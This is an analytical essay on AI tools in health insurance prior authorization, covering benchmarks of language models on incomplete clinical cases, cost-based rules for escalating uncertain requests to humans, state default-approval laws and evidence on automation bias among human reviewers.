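A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell a reviewer whether the file lacks information or the case is too hard for the model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could make this distinction about questions they were given. The models were generally better at recognising that a question lacked necessary information than at recognising their own limits. On questions that required factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 on the first task and 29 on the second. The study did not test insurance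 cases, but a model that mistook its own limits for missing information would lead an insurer to ask hospitals for records that nobody needs.

### "Not shown to meet" and "shown not to meet"

Without the physiotherapist's assessment, the hip patient's file does not show that she needs skilled care every day. If the assessment arrives and describes her walking and climbing stairs unaided, the file shows that she probably doesn't need it. Software with only two possible outputs would report "criteria not met" in both cases.

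*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) tests how well models judge whether patients meet the conditions for joining a trial. It uses the label NOT_MET when a patient does not meet a condition and INSUFFICIENT when there is not enough evidence to tell. INSUFFICIENT describes the evidence and does not depend on the model's confidence falling below a cutoff, so a model could be 99% confident that the evidence is insufficient.

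One scenario in CliniCARE-Bench shows why the difference matters. The system must determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, which would show up as a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. One sufficiently raised reading supports a "Yes", but a "No" requires at least two readings without such a rise, because a single normal reading could have missed the peak. If the only reading is normal, the verdict is therefore "Lack of Data". If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the verdict is "Medically Ambiguous", because the usual thresholds don't apply.

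The 16 AI systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested gave the right verdict in 65% to 76% of cases. All of them gave a definite verdict on undecidable cases more often than they withheld one on decidable cases.

An insurer can reasonably expect whoever requests payment to supply the evidence, and it can't wait indefinitely. If the assessment never comes, a denial may be permissible, but the letter should give the missing assessment as the reason. The surgeon can then respond by sending that one document. If the letter says instead that the patient doesn't need skilled care, the surgeon may spend the appeal arguing about the patient's hip rather than sending the assessment.

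### When missing data cannot change the answer

A case with an incomplete file is still determinable if every possible value of the missing items leads to the same answer. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with CHADS2, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. Two points or more means high risk. Patients A and B below come from the paper, and patient C adds the opposite result.

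| Patient | The file shows | Missing | Possible score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aged 80, heart failure | Blood pressure, diabetes, stroke | 2 to 6 | Yes |
| B | High blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes | Age, stroke | 1 to 4 | Cannot tell |
| C | Aged 60, no heart failure, diabetes or stroke | Blood pressure | 0 or 1 | No |

When items are missing from a case, its score could range from a lowest possible value, S_min, to a highest, S_max. The case is settled if both values fall on the same side of the threshold θ (S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ). Otherwise, the missing items could change the answer.

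The same calculation shows which missing information to request. Patient B's age is easy to find out, and if she is 75 or older, she has two points and nobody needs to look for her stroke history. If she is younger, the decision depends on her stroke history. A system that pends every incomplete file would delay A and C unnecessarily.

The method also works with probabilities. Suppose the insurer in the chest-pain example knows only that reflux and muscle pain have a combined probability of 70%, and that the other 30% belongs to unlisted conditions with risks between 10% and 50%. Humpherys and Jones calculate that the patient's overall risk must lie between 3.1% and 15.1%. This whole range is above the 2% threshold, so the insurer can approve the scan without seeing the full list.

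### How language models handle incomplete cases

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models can tell determinable cases from undeterminable ones. It used 94 short patient descriptions based on 16 scoring systems that doctors use. Thirty-two were complete, 30 had gaps that could not change the answer, and 32 had gaps that could. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". Each model was tested only on scoring systems it had first explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules could not account for its mistakes.

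The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the eight models.

| Patient description | Answer only | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning plus a strong warning against mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93–100% | 96–100% | 96–100% |
| Incomplete but determinable | 80–100% | 79–100% | 62–100% |
| Undeterminable | 11–64% | 36–73% | 43–86% |

The model that scored 11% was GPT-5.2, which reached 57% with step-by-step reasoning. The warning made most models more cautious, but sometimes on cases that could be determined. Llama 4 Maverick improved from 73% to 86% on the undeterminable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on the determinable ones.

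The most common mistake, and the most worrying for coverage decisions, is assuming a plausible value for missing information. Of the 125 wrong answers that models gave with step-by-step reasoning, 102 involved this mistake. One patient had pancreatitis, which counts as severe if at least three of eight findings are abnormal. Four findings were normal and four were missing, so anywhere from zero to four could have been abnormal. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing findings, reasoned that three abnormal results were unlikely and answered "Not met". An insurer's tool that did this would treat a missing note as evidence against the patient.

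GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, a quick check of a baby's condition. It abstained because the description left out muscle tone, but the baby already had the seven points needed for a normal score, and muscle tone could only have raised the total.

Later models do much better, at least on an easier task. In *When to Stop Asking*, the model sees two incomplete cases and picks the one it can settle, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 chose the wrong case in 34% of pairs without extended reasoning and in 1.7% at the maximum reasoning setting.

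However, error rates rose when the researchers added one relevant fact to the undeterminable case, chosen not to settle it. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 10% to 24.2%. GPT-5.5 went from two errors in 120 pairs to six, which could be chance. If the same thing happens with real files, a long file may look sufficient when it isn't. For example, forty pages of surgical notes might not mention the stairs to the patient's flat.

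For criteria based on a point total, ordinary software can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. The language model would then only have to extract the facts and mark which are missing, although it could get that wrong too.

### Whether written criteria remove the doubt

An insurer might object that this exaggerates the problem, because reviewers work from written criteria and a request either meets them or doesn't. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) takes this idea further by using a language model to translate a section of a health policy into a logical rule that is true exactly when the policy covers the claim. Once someone enters the facts, the rule can only return yes or no.

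The objection is partly right. Medicare Advantage insurers approve most requests in full, and the models in ClinDet-Bench were nearly perfect when the criteria were exact and nothing was missing. But someone has to answer yes or no to "could she get this care safely at home?" before a logical rule can run, so the doubt about "safely" moves from the rule to its inputs. Exact criteria also don't supply missing records, which is why CHADS2 can't classify patient B even though it is completely precise.

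An insurer could replace "safely" with something measurable, such as whether the patient can walk 50 metres. This would make the criterion clearer but some decisions worse. For example, a woman who can walk 60 metres but can't climb the two flights of stairs to her flat would not qualify for the nursing facility, even though she couldn't get into her home. CMS also requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider individual circumstances, which limits how far they can rely on such measures.

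Written criteria can still leave doubt about how a case should be decided. To produce their reference answers, Chatrath and colleagues had three leading AI systems judge 750 cases using the full decision criteria, and the systems disagreed on 194, about a quarter. Some of the disagreements were probably plain mistakes, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so the share may well be lower in ordinary insurance work.

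Awan and Raza looked at the problem from the doctor's side. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote prior authorization letters for 45 invented patients without seeing the insurers' criteria, and the researchers marked each letter out of 12. The paper, published in March 2026, names four requests on which it says all three models fell short:

- mavacamten, a recent drug for a thickened heart muscle
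- sacubitril/valsartan, a drug for heart failure
- CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells, for lymphoma
- hyaluronic acid injections for arthritic knees

The paper calls these "universal failure" scenarios, which is too strong, since no letter in the study scored below 10. Its results also show perfect scores for Claude in cardiology and oncology, so the knee injections were the only request on which all three models lost marks.

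Awan and Raza think these requests are difficult because the approval criteria are new, differ between insurers or leave a lot to the insurer's discretion. They advise that software flag such requests for a clinician instead of producing a standard letter. The advice is sensible, although four cases are weak evidence for it. An insurer's own system would avoid some of the difficulty because it could look up the insurer's current rule for mavacamten, but this would help much less with the knee injections, where the evidence is mixed.

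## The case for escalating uncertain requests instead of denying them

A system that can't judge a request reliably can approve it, pend it, escalate it, recommend a denial to a human reviewer, or deny it outright. These actions differ in what the patient can do in the meantime and in who has to act before anything changes.

| Action | The patient's position while it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
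| Approve | She can start the care | The approval's end date, or a later review |
| Pend | She waits while someone looks for a missing record | The record arrives, or time runs out |
| Escalate | She waits while a human judges the request | The human decides |
| Recommend denial | She waits while a human judges the request with the software's unfavourable verdict attached | The human decides |
| Deny | She goes without, pays for the care herself or appeals | A successful appeal |

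Under the federal rule described in CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, an insurer must respond by approving the request and stating when the approval ends, denying it for a specific reason, or asking for more information. Escalating a request and recommending denial are both internal steps, so until the insurer responds, the hip patient's hospital can't tell which one the AI has taken.

### Harm from delay

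Waiting for approval can injure a patient. *AI Use in Prior Authorization* (Kannry, Koski and Toscos, 2026), a briefing for the American Medical Informatics Association, describes an 86-year-old woman whose motorized wheelchair has broken. A largely automated process denies her a new one because she hasn't had physical therapy in the past five years or tried a cane or walker. After more exchanges, she receives another denial, this time on the grounds that she already has a motorized wheelchair. When her doctor finally speaks to a person at the insurer, the insurer approves the wheelchair immediately, but by then she has fallen at home and broken her hip.

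The case is a scenario for discussion, so it can't show how often this happens. The same briefing cites Murphy, Beauchamp and colleagues' systematic review of 25 studies on prior authorization. Twenty of the studies reported delays or gaps in treatment, and 12 of those reported adverse events as a result. These are counts of studies, and researchers may have chosen to study treatments where they expected trouble. HMP Global Learning Network's *North Dakota enacts prior authorization law curb health coverage delays* cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which 93% of physicians reported that prior authorization delayed care. That figure doesn't measure how many patients waited or for how long.

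Delay is a drawback of escalating, but also of denying, since a patient who wins an appeal has waited for two decisions. The woman in the scenario waited through several denials before a human looked at her case properly. Escalating her first request would probably have got her the wheelchair sooner.

### The threshold rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should hand over an uncertain case. The system answers only if the probability of its most likely answer reaches a threshold. Otherwise it rejects the case, which here means passing it to someone else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers. If rejecting a case is a fifth as bad as a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Researchers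 still use the rule as a standard, for example in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025).

That version treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In coverage decisions, a wrongful denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, so the rule needs a separate penalty for each.

Let p be the chance that a request meets the coverage rules. Let C_D be the cost of a wrongful denial, C_A the cost of approving a request that doesn't meet the rules, and C_R the cost of a human review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

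- Deny: p × C_D
- Approve: (1 − p) × C_A
- Escalate: C_R

Denying is better than escalating when p × C_D is less than C_R, which means p < C_R / C_D. Approving is better than escalating when (1 − p) × C_A is less than C_R, which means p > 1 − C_R / C_A. The system should escalate when p is between these thresholds.

Suppose a wrongful denial costs $20,000, a wrongful approval costs $2,000 and a review costs $100. Denying a request then has a lower expected cost than reviewing it only if the probability that it should be approved is below the lower threshold, 100 / 20,000 = 0.005. Approving it has a lower expected cost than reviewing it only if that probability is above the upper threshold, 1 − 100 / 2,000 = 0.95.

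| Chance that the request meets the rules | Cost of denying | Cost of approving | Cost of escalating | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $40 | $1,996 | $100 | Deny |
| 1% | $200 | $1,980 | $100 | Escalate |
| 10% | $2,000 | $1,800 | $100 | Escalate |
| 50% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | Escalate |
| 98% | $19,600 | $40 | $100 | Approve |

A system should escalate a request even when it estimates a 99% chance that the request fails the criteria, because a 1% chance of a $20,000 mistake has an expected cost of $200, while a review costs $100. If no reviewer were available, the system should approve any request with more than about a 9% chance of meeting the criteria, because approving it would have a lower expected cost than denying it.

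The $100 cost of escalating doesn't include the harm of waiting. Suppose the delay does $500 of harm to a patient who qualifies, so that the expected cost of escalating is $100 + p × $500. The threshold for denial rises only from 0.0050 to 0.0051, but the threshold for approval falls from 0.95 to 0.76. In this example, the harm of delay is a good reason to approve more requests without review, but it hardly supports denying more.

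*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system only has to determine which side of a threshold p is on, not its exact value. Whether the hip patient's chance is 30% or 60%, her request should go to a human. Precision matters most near the lower threshold, where a small error can be expensive. If the system estimates the chance at 0.4% and it is really 4%, the expected cost of denying her is $800 rather than $80.

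*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown in practice, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what a wrongful denial costs. However, the case for escalation holds across fairly large changes in that estimate. If a wrongful denial cost only $5,000, the system should still escalate any request whose chance of meeting the rules is above 2% and below the approval threshold.

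### If the reviewer follows the recommendation

The derivation assumed a reviewer who always decides correctly. If the reviewer instead always agrees with the system's recommendation to deny, a qualifying patient loses her coverage just as she would have without a review. The expected cost is then C_R + p × C_D, which exceeds the expected cost of denying her outright by the $100 spent on the review.

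Most reviewers are somewhere between these extremes. If a reviewer corrects a share r of the wrongful denials that reach her, escalating a request costs C_R + (1 − r) × p × C_D, leaving aside any invalid requests she approves by mistake. This is cheaper than denying only if r × p × C_D is more than C_R. If requests have a 5% chance of meeting the rules, she must correct at least one wrongful denial in ten to justify the $100 cost of her review. At a 1% chance, she must correct at least half.

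Automation bias lowers r, and experiments suggest that people often follow a machine's wrong advice. If an insurer attaches "criteria not met" to an escalated request, the reviewer may therefore be less likely to notice that the recommendation is wrong. The recommendation could also help her by pointing to a page she would have missed, so whether to show it depends on how it affects the mistakes she makes.

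### If the insurer counts only its own costs

In the example, the patient bears most of the $20,000. An insurer that counts only the expense of handling appeals will reach a very different answer.

If patients appeal wrongful denials at 11.5%, the rate for all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, and each appeal costs the insurer $500 (an invented figure), a wrongful denial costs the insurer about $58 on average. Denying a request therefore costs less than the $100 review even when the request certainly meets the rules, so escalation never saves the insurer money. If a wrongful approval still costs $2,000, the insurer's cheapest policy is to deny every request with less than about a 97% chance of meeting the rules and approve the rest. The incentive to deny is even stronger if the insurer counts the care it avoids paying for when a qualifying patient gives up.

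The example leaves out some of the costs that real insurers face when they wrongly deny a request. Regulators can fine them, members can sue them, and a bad reputation can lead employers or patients to choose another insurer. A patient who goes untreated may also need more expensive care later, while the insurer still covers her. If these costs added even $150 to the expected cost of each wrongful denial, the insurer would save money by escalating a request with a 50% chance of meeting the rules.

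The arithmetic suggests that an insurer's own cost-benefit analysis is a poor way to set the thresholds unless the insurer has to bear more of the patient's loss. It doesn't show what any particular insurer does.

### The approve-or-refer design

The threshold rule lets a system deny a request that is unlikely enough to meet the rules. An approve-or-refer design removes that option, so a human decides every request that the software can't approve, however weak it looks. Nearly all the states and plans that told MACPAC they automate decisions reported using this design. The case for it depends on several claims, some stronger than others.

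One argument for escalating is that a wrongful denial is usually worse than a wrongful approval and harder to correct. This is surely true for the hip patient, because a denial could send her home to two flights of stairs. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval either, but the insurer can audit its approvals and review a long stay again after a week. The argument is weaker for treatments that can seriously injure a patient who doesn't need them.

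The design also assumes that software can't reliably identify the requests that are safe to deny. In the example, an insurer would have to show that fewer than one in 200 of the proposed denials are wrong. To be about 95% confident of that, it would need independent doctors to re-examine roughly 600 of them and find no mistakes. A large insurer could afford this, but it would have to repeat the review for different services and after policy changes. Even a well-calibrated tool might pass the test overall and still fail for an unusual group of patients.

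The weakest part of the argument is the claim that human reviewers correct enough errors to justify their cost. An approve-or-refer system isn't allowed to deny requests, but nothing in the design stops it from recommending denial, writing an unfavourable summary or passing cases to a doctor who has seconds to read them. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter version, in which insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny.

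Finally, supporters of escalation argue that insurers would gain little by automating denials, because most requests are approved and most of the potential time savings are therefore in approvals. If each review cost a hypothetical $100, having a human examine all 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024 would cost $410 million, or about $12 per member for the year. Much of this would not be an extra expense, because federal rules already require a professional to review denials based on medical necessity.

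### Objections to approve-or-refer

#### Needless or harmful care

A system that can approve care but not deny it may approve care that patients don't need. In a white paper on prior authorization, NAIC (2025) presents insurers' argument that unnecessary scans expose patients to radiation and produce false alarms that lead to more tests. Insurers also argue that prior authorization may catch high-risk drugs for elderly patients, overuse of opioids, or cancer treatment for someone who may not have cancer. NAIC considers these concerns legitimate but says it is hard to determine how often prior authorization prevents such harm.

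There is better evidence that prior authorization saves money. A 2023 study by Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, cited by NAIC, found that prior authorization restrictions in Medicare's drug benefit cut drug spending by $96 per beneficiary a year and generated only about $10 in paperwork costs. When South Carolina's Medicaid programme dropped prior authorization for rehabilitative behavioural health services in 2014, weekly spending on them reportedly rose from $300,000 to $2 million, and the state later reinstated the requirement. The actuarial firm Milliman, working for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, estimated that abolishing prior authorization would add almost $30 a month to commercial premiums for each member.

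All of these figures compare prior authorization with no prior authorization. Under approve-or-refer, insurers keep the requirement and humans can still deny requests, so most of the savings should remain. The risk is mistaken automatic approvals, which an insurer can limit by raising the approval threshold for dangerous services. If wrongly approving a toxic drug cost $50,000, the software should approve a request for it only if the request has at least a 99.8% chance of meeting the rules. That threshold would probably send nearly every request for the drug to a specialist.

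#### Slower decisions

Human review takes time, so if software refers too many requests, a queue builds up and patients with strong cases wait behind patients with weak ones. One managed care plan told MACPAC that insurers may struggle to meet turnaround deadlines without advances in automation.

Many requests need a missing document rather than human judgement, however. Brian Covino is chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which sells prior authorization software to insurers. In Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), Covino gives the example of a procedure that requires an MRI scan beforehand. If the scan is missing, the software detects this while the doctor's office is submitting the request and immediately prompts the office for it. Covino says such prompts have reduced missing-information problems by 30% to 40%, and that denial rates have fallen as a result. These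 are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the mechanism is plausible. A prompt at submission may replace a week of waiting with a few minutes of searching by the doctor's staff.

Covino also says that 85% to 90% of requests are often complete and appropriate enough for approval within about a minute. If that is right, an insurer can shorten the queue for human review without letting software deny anything.

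#### Software that is more accurate than the reviewer

If AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors, sending cases to doctors might make decisions worse. Covino says the company's regular audits show its fully trained models are more accurate than humans. But the examples in the interview are about finding information in medical documents. Software may well be better at that, since it can read 400 pages without getting tired, but finding the therapist's note is a different task from deciding whether the patient could manage safely at home. Covino doesn't use the claim to argue for automated denials, and calls the rule against them "non-negotiable".

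A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be useful if she makes different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 requests all meet the coverage rules, and the software would wrongly deny 4% of them and doctors 6%. If the software can only approve requests or refer them to doctors, it approves 960 and refers 40. If the doctors' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, they would wrongly deny only two or three of the 40. The real number would be higher, because doctors and the software will probably get some of the same hard cases wrong. But even if the doctors repeated half of the software's mistakes, 20 patients would get care that the software alone would have refused. However, doctors will also approve some requests that the software would have correctly denied.

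Better software could weaken this argument. If independent audits showed that almost none of its proposed denials were wrong, human review would cost more than it saved. The only reasons to keep human reviewers would then be the law and the patient's interest in having a person accountable for the decision.

#### Automatic approval and who gets denied

When software approves some requests automatically, it also determines which patients face a reviewer. Suppose two groups of patients each submit 1,000 requests that meet the rules. The software approves 90% of the first group's requests and 70% of the second's, perhaps because the second group's records are thinner, and sends the rest to reviewers. If reviewers wrongly deny 5% of the valid requests they see from each group, the first group suffers 5 wrongful denials and the second suffers 15. Patients in the second group are three times as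 likely to lose care they should have had, even though the software denied no one and the reviewers treated both groups alike.

Such differences are quite likely. Mello and colleagues warn that medical records often lack information on patients' social support, and that this can make the tools less accurate, particularly for historically marginalized patients. A state official told MACPAC that people on Medicaid may have fewer electronic records than the general population.

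A referral can also influence the reviewer. If she knows the software approves every easy case, she can infer that it found something lacking in each file she opens, even if it gives no recommendation. An insurer could weaken this signal by mixing some clearly approvable requests into her queue, but those patients would wait longer than necessary.

Mello and colleagues report a fear that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process". Insurers might require more of them. When a review costs $100, an insurer has a reason not to require one for a $150 scan. If software can approve most requests for pennies, the insurer might require prior authorization for the scan, and some patients who previously needed no permission would have their requests referred to a reviewer. This is a good objection, and approve-or-refer does not address it. Limiting which services need prior authorization would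 address it directly.

### When nobody decides in time

An escalated request can still end in a denial if it sits in a queue too long, because a missed deadline counts as a denial under the Medicare Advantage regulation reproduced by FindLaw. If the software refers the hip patient's request and no one opens it before the deadline, she is in the same legal position as someone whose request a doctor denied, but she has no letter giving the reasons or explaining how to appeal.

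The CMS rule that shortened the deadlines starting in 2026 does not automatically approve requests that insurers fail to decide on time, according to HFMA, a healthcare finance association. Jerry Penso, head of the American Medical Group Association, had argued for automatic approval. The rule suggests that Medicare Advantage insurers may face sanctions and fines for persistent noncompliance, but those penalties do little for a patient already waiting on a late decision.

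Some states instead default to approval for the insurance they regulate. NAIC says "a few jurisdictions" do this and gives Michigan and New Hampshire as examples. Indiana's law goes further by authorizing the care if the reviewer breaks any requirement of the state's prior authorization chapter, even one unrelated to timing, according to Counsel Stack's *Automatic authorization for failure to comply with deadlines or requirements* (2026). North Dakota's version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Becker's *State laws now in effect push insurers for quicker prior authorization responses*. A supporter told Government Technology that this "default to 'yes'" keeps insurers from holding up care.

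The statutes differ in how easily an insurer can get more time. The table uses NAIC's summary for Michigan and the texts on the legal research site Counsel Stack for Tennessee and North Dakota.

| Rule | Deadline for a standard request | A missed deadline counts as | How the insurer can get more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 7 days | Denial | Extending by up to 14 days on limited grounds, with written reasons to the patient |
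| Michigan | 7 days | Approval | Asking for more information, which allows 7 days from its arrival |
| Tennessee | 7 days | Approval | Asking for more information, which allows 5 days from its arrival, within a 17-day limit |
| North Dakota | 7 days after the insurer has all necessary information | Approval | The period doesn't begin while information is missing |

With the same invented costs, a forgotten request that has a 50% chance of meeting the rules costs an average of $10,000 if it is denied by default and $1,000 if it is approved by default. Approval is the better default whenever the chance is above about 9%. Many escalated requests should be well above that, since the software refers some of them only because a criterion is vague or a case is unusual. Denial could be the better default for a dangerous treatment, because wrongly approving it might cost as much as wrongly denying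 it.

Automatic approval also changes what the insurer does before the deadline. An insurer with an unread file on day six may hire more reviewers, or it may deny the request or ask for another record just to stop the clock. Software makes the last two very easy. Tennessee's law somewhat limits repeated requests for records by requiring the insurer to request all the additional information it needs, which makes it harder to ask for one document at a time. But a doctor who doesn't send the records within the 17 days has to start again with a new request. In North Dakota, "necessary information" includes the results of any face-to-face evaluation or second opinion that may be required, and a patient could wait weeks for either.

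An insurer can set a safer default without a state law requiring it. Its system could track the time left on each escalated request, move urgent ones to the front and alert a supervisor well before the deadline. Insurers already authorize nursing-facility stays a week or so at a time, so if no medical director could review the hip patient's file in time, the insurer could approve her first week and finish the review while she was in rehabilitation.

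## Automation bias in human reviewers

Escalating a doubtful request helps the patient only if r, the share of the software's mistakes that the reviewer corrects, is high enough. One reason to expect a low r is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that should lead one to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

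Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes in a study of child welfare staff. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a medical director might deny the hip patient's stay because the software reports "criteria not met", even though the therapist noted that she can't get out of bed alone. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software didn't flag it. For example, a nurse might miss the two flights of stairs because she relied on a summary that left them out.

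### Other reasons to agree with the software

A reviewer is justified in following a tool's recommendation if the tool has a strong record on similar cases and nothing in the file contradicts the recommendation, even if it turns out to be wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is automation bias only if she had contrary evidence or could easily have looked it up.

A reviewer may also be anchored, meaning that the first figure or conclusion she reads pulls her judgement towards it. A colleague's handwritten summary can have the same effect as a machine's. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-written summaries give medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They also report a concern that insurers press reviewers to follow the software closely. A reviewer who gives in to that pressure may know that the recommendation is wrong, in which case her problem is obedience, which training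 in critical thinking won't fix.

An insurer or a researcher could tell these apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Reason for agreeing | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | Mix wrong recommendations with right ones, in files that contain the contrary evidence | She follows the right ones and rejects most of the wrong ones |
| Automation bias | Have her judge the full file, then show her a wrong recommendation that she is free to ignore | She drops a correct judgement |
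| Anchoring on a summary | Give the same summary to some reviewers before the file and to others after it | Decisions land closer to the summary when it comes first |
| Obedience | Keep the file and recommendation the same, but stop counting overrides in some reviewers' evaluations | Those reviewers override more often |

The test for automation bias detects only errors of commission. A reviewer who has already read the whole file can't overlook a page because of the software, so measuring omissions requires giving the same files to other reviewers without a recommendation and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

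*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applied the automation bias test to experts in pathology. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They had first been wrong in 29 of these and right in the other 38, so the researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must have been higher among those where an expert could have dropped a correct answer for a false one.

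People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the readers significantly less accurate under either label. Replacing the software's recommendation with a nurse's might therefore do little to stop reviewers from following bad advice.

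The clearest evidence of obedience comes from Chile's public health fund, Fonasa, and concerns doctors who issue sick leave. ISCI's *The implementation of novel interventions* describes how the economists Pablo Celhay and Nicolás Figueroa divided doctors from the top 5% of issuers into three groups. One group received a message that they were among the country's highest issuers, another received the same message with a reminder that Fonasa had the power to intervene, and a control group received no message. After twelve months, sick leave had fallen by 12% in the first group and 20% in the second. Neither message contained any fact about a patient. Some doctors may have learned from the first message that they were unusual, but the reminder added only that Fonasa might act.

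Celhay and Figueroa also tested an alert that showed doctors how long leave normally lasts for a diagnosis. Very long leaves became shorter and the rest became longer, with no clear change overall. Anchoring would have this effect, although doctors may also have learned something from the figures. If forecasts from a tool such as nH Predict had the same effect, they would lengthen some nursing-facility stays and shorten others, and the average would not reveal either change.

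### The pop-up in Chilean clinics

The field study closest to coverage review also comes from Chile. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) studied the Asociación Chilena de Seguridad (ACHS), a non-profit insurer that covers about 2.6 million workers for accidents and illnesses caused by their jobs. Doctors in its 82 clinics treat patients and decide whether the insurer must pay. A patient whose injury counts as work-related gets free treatment and full wages while off work. To decide, the doctor has to consider how the accident happened, what the patient's job involves and whether the condition existed before.

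More than half of ACHS's doctors leave each year, so many have little experience of these decisions. To help them, the insurer trained a model on coverage decisions from 2018 to June 2019 and used it to pick out diagnoses that were probably not work-related. When doctors entered one of these diagnoses, they saw a message that, based on past decisions by ACHS doctors, it had "a high probability of being ineligible for coverage". The software had no information about how the patient had been hurt, so the message depended only on the diagnosis.

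ACHS introduced the pop-up on November 8, 2019 in 25 randomly chosen clinics, and in the rest on February 17, 2020. The researchers could therefore compare clinics with and without it, before and after, for diagnoses that triggered the message and diagnoses that didn't. In simplified form, they estimated

coverage = β × (pop-up clinic × pilot period × alert diagnosis) + γ × (pop-up clinic × pilot period) + controls,

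where the controls include the doctor, the diagnosis group, the date and the patient's age, sex and industry. β measures how much more coverage changed for alert diagnoses than for other diagnoses in the same clinics, and γ measures the change in those other diagnoses. The total change for an alert diagnosis is β + γ.

| Outcome | Average rate | β | β + γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor grants coverage | 35% of visits | −3.9 points (11%) | −2.8 points (8%) |
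| Committee reverses the doctor | 3% of visits | −1.9 points (63%) | −1.0 point (about a third) |

Alé-Chilet and colleagues emphasise the β figures, which is reasonable because neither γ was distinguishable from zero. However, the effect on reversals looks much smaller in the last column. The coverage estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error of 1.8 points implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 7.4 points.

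These figures exclude diagnoses that doctors had almost always or almost never covered. When the researchers included every diagnosis, the fall was 2.0 points and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the pop-up mainly affected diagnoses with middling coverage rates, where doctors had the most room for doubt. An AI tool that escalates uncertain requests with a recommendation attached would send reviewers that kind of case.

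#### Whether the committee could detect wrongful denials

The reversals in the table come from a committee in each clinic of the head physician, the administrative manager and an assistant. It meets daily to review the previous day's decisions, and its verdict is final within the insurer's process. The members knew the pilot was running but not which cases had triggered a pop-up, so Alé-Chilet and colleagues treat the fall in reversals as evidence that doctors were making better decisions.

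That is fair evidence about coverage granted by mistake, but very weak evidence about coverage refused by mistake. The committee reversed a refusal in only 0.3% of visits, although doctors refused coverage in about two-thirds of the visits in the main sample. Perhaps the doctors made almost no wrongful refusals, or the committee's procedure may have missed them. The head physician checks for inconsistencies between what the patient told the front desk and what the patient told the doctor. The manager looks for oddities in the story, such as a worker who blames a 100-kilogram box when the employer has no boxes that heavy. Both checks are good at finding reasons to withdraw coverage, but they offer no obvious way to notice a patient whom the doctor misunderstood. The committee also works through a list ordered by an algorithm and stops when its time runs out, so it may not reach every refusal.

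Together, the two results imply that about two more patients per 100 visits with an alert diagnosis ended up without coverage, because doctors granted it about 3.9 fewer times and the committee took it away only about 1.9 fewer times. Using the β + γ column gives nearly the same answer (2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8). The committee would have left these patients covered if the doctor had approved them. They could be ineligible patients whom the committee usually misses, or eligible patients who lost their wages because of the alert. The study can't show which, and its estimates are imprecise enough that the true number could be zero. To find out which kind of patient they were, ACHS would have needed independent doctors to re-examine a sample of the refusals.

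#### Why the doctors changed their decisions

Doctors who had worked for the insurer longer reacted more strongly to the pop-up, with the fall in coverage growing by 1.6 points for each extra year. Doctors who had been the most generous before the pilot also reacted more strongly than the others. If the pop-up worked by informing doctors, the newest ones should have reacted most, since they had the most to learn. According to the paper's abstract, both information and a change in preferences explain the effect, but these results mostly support a change in preferences.

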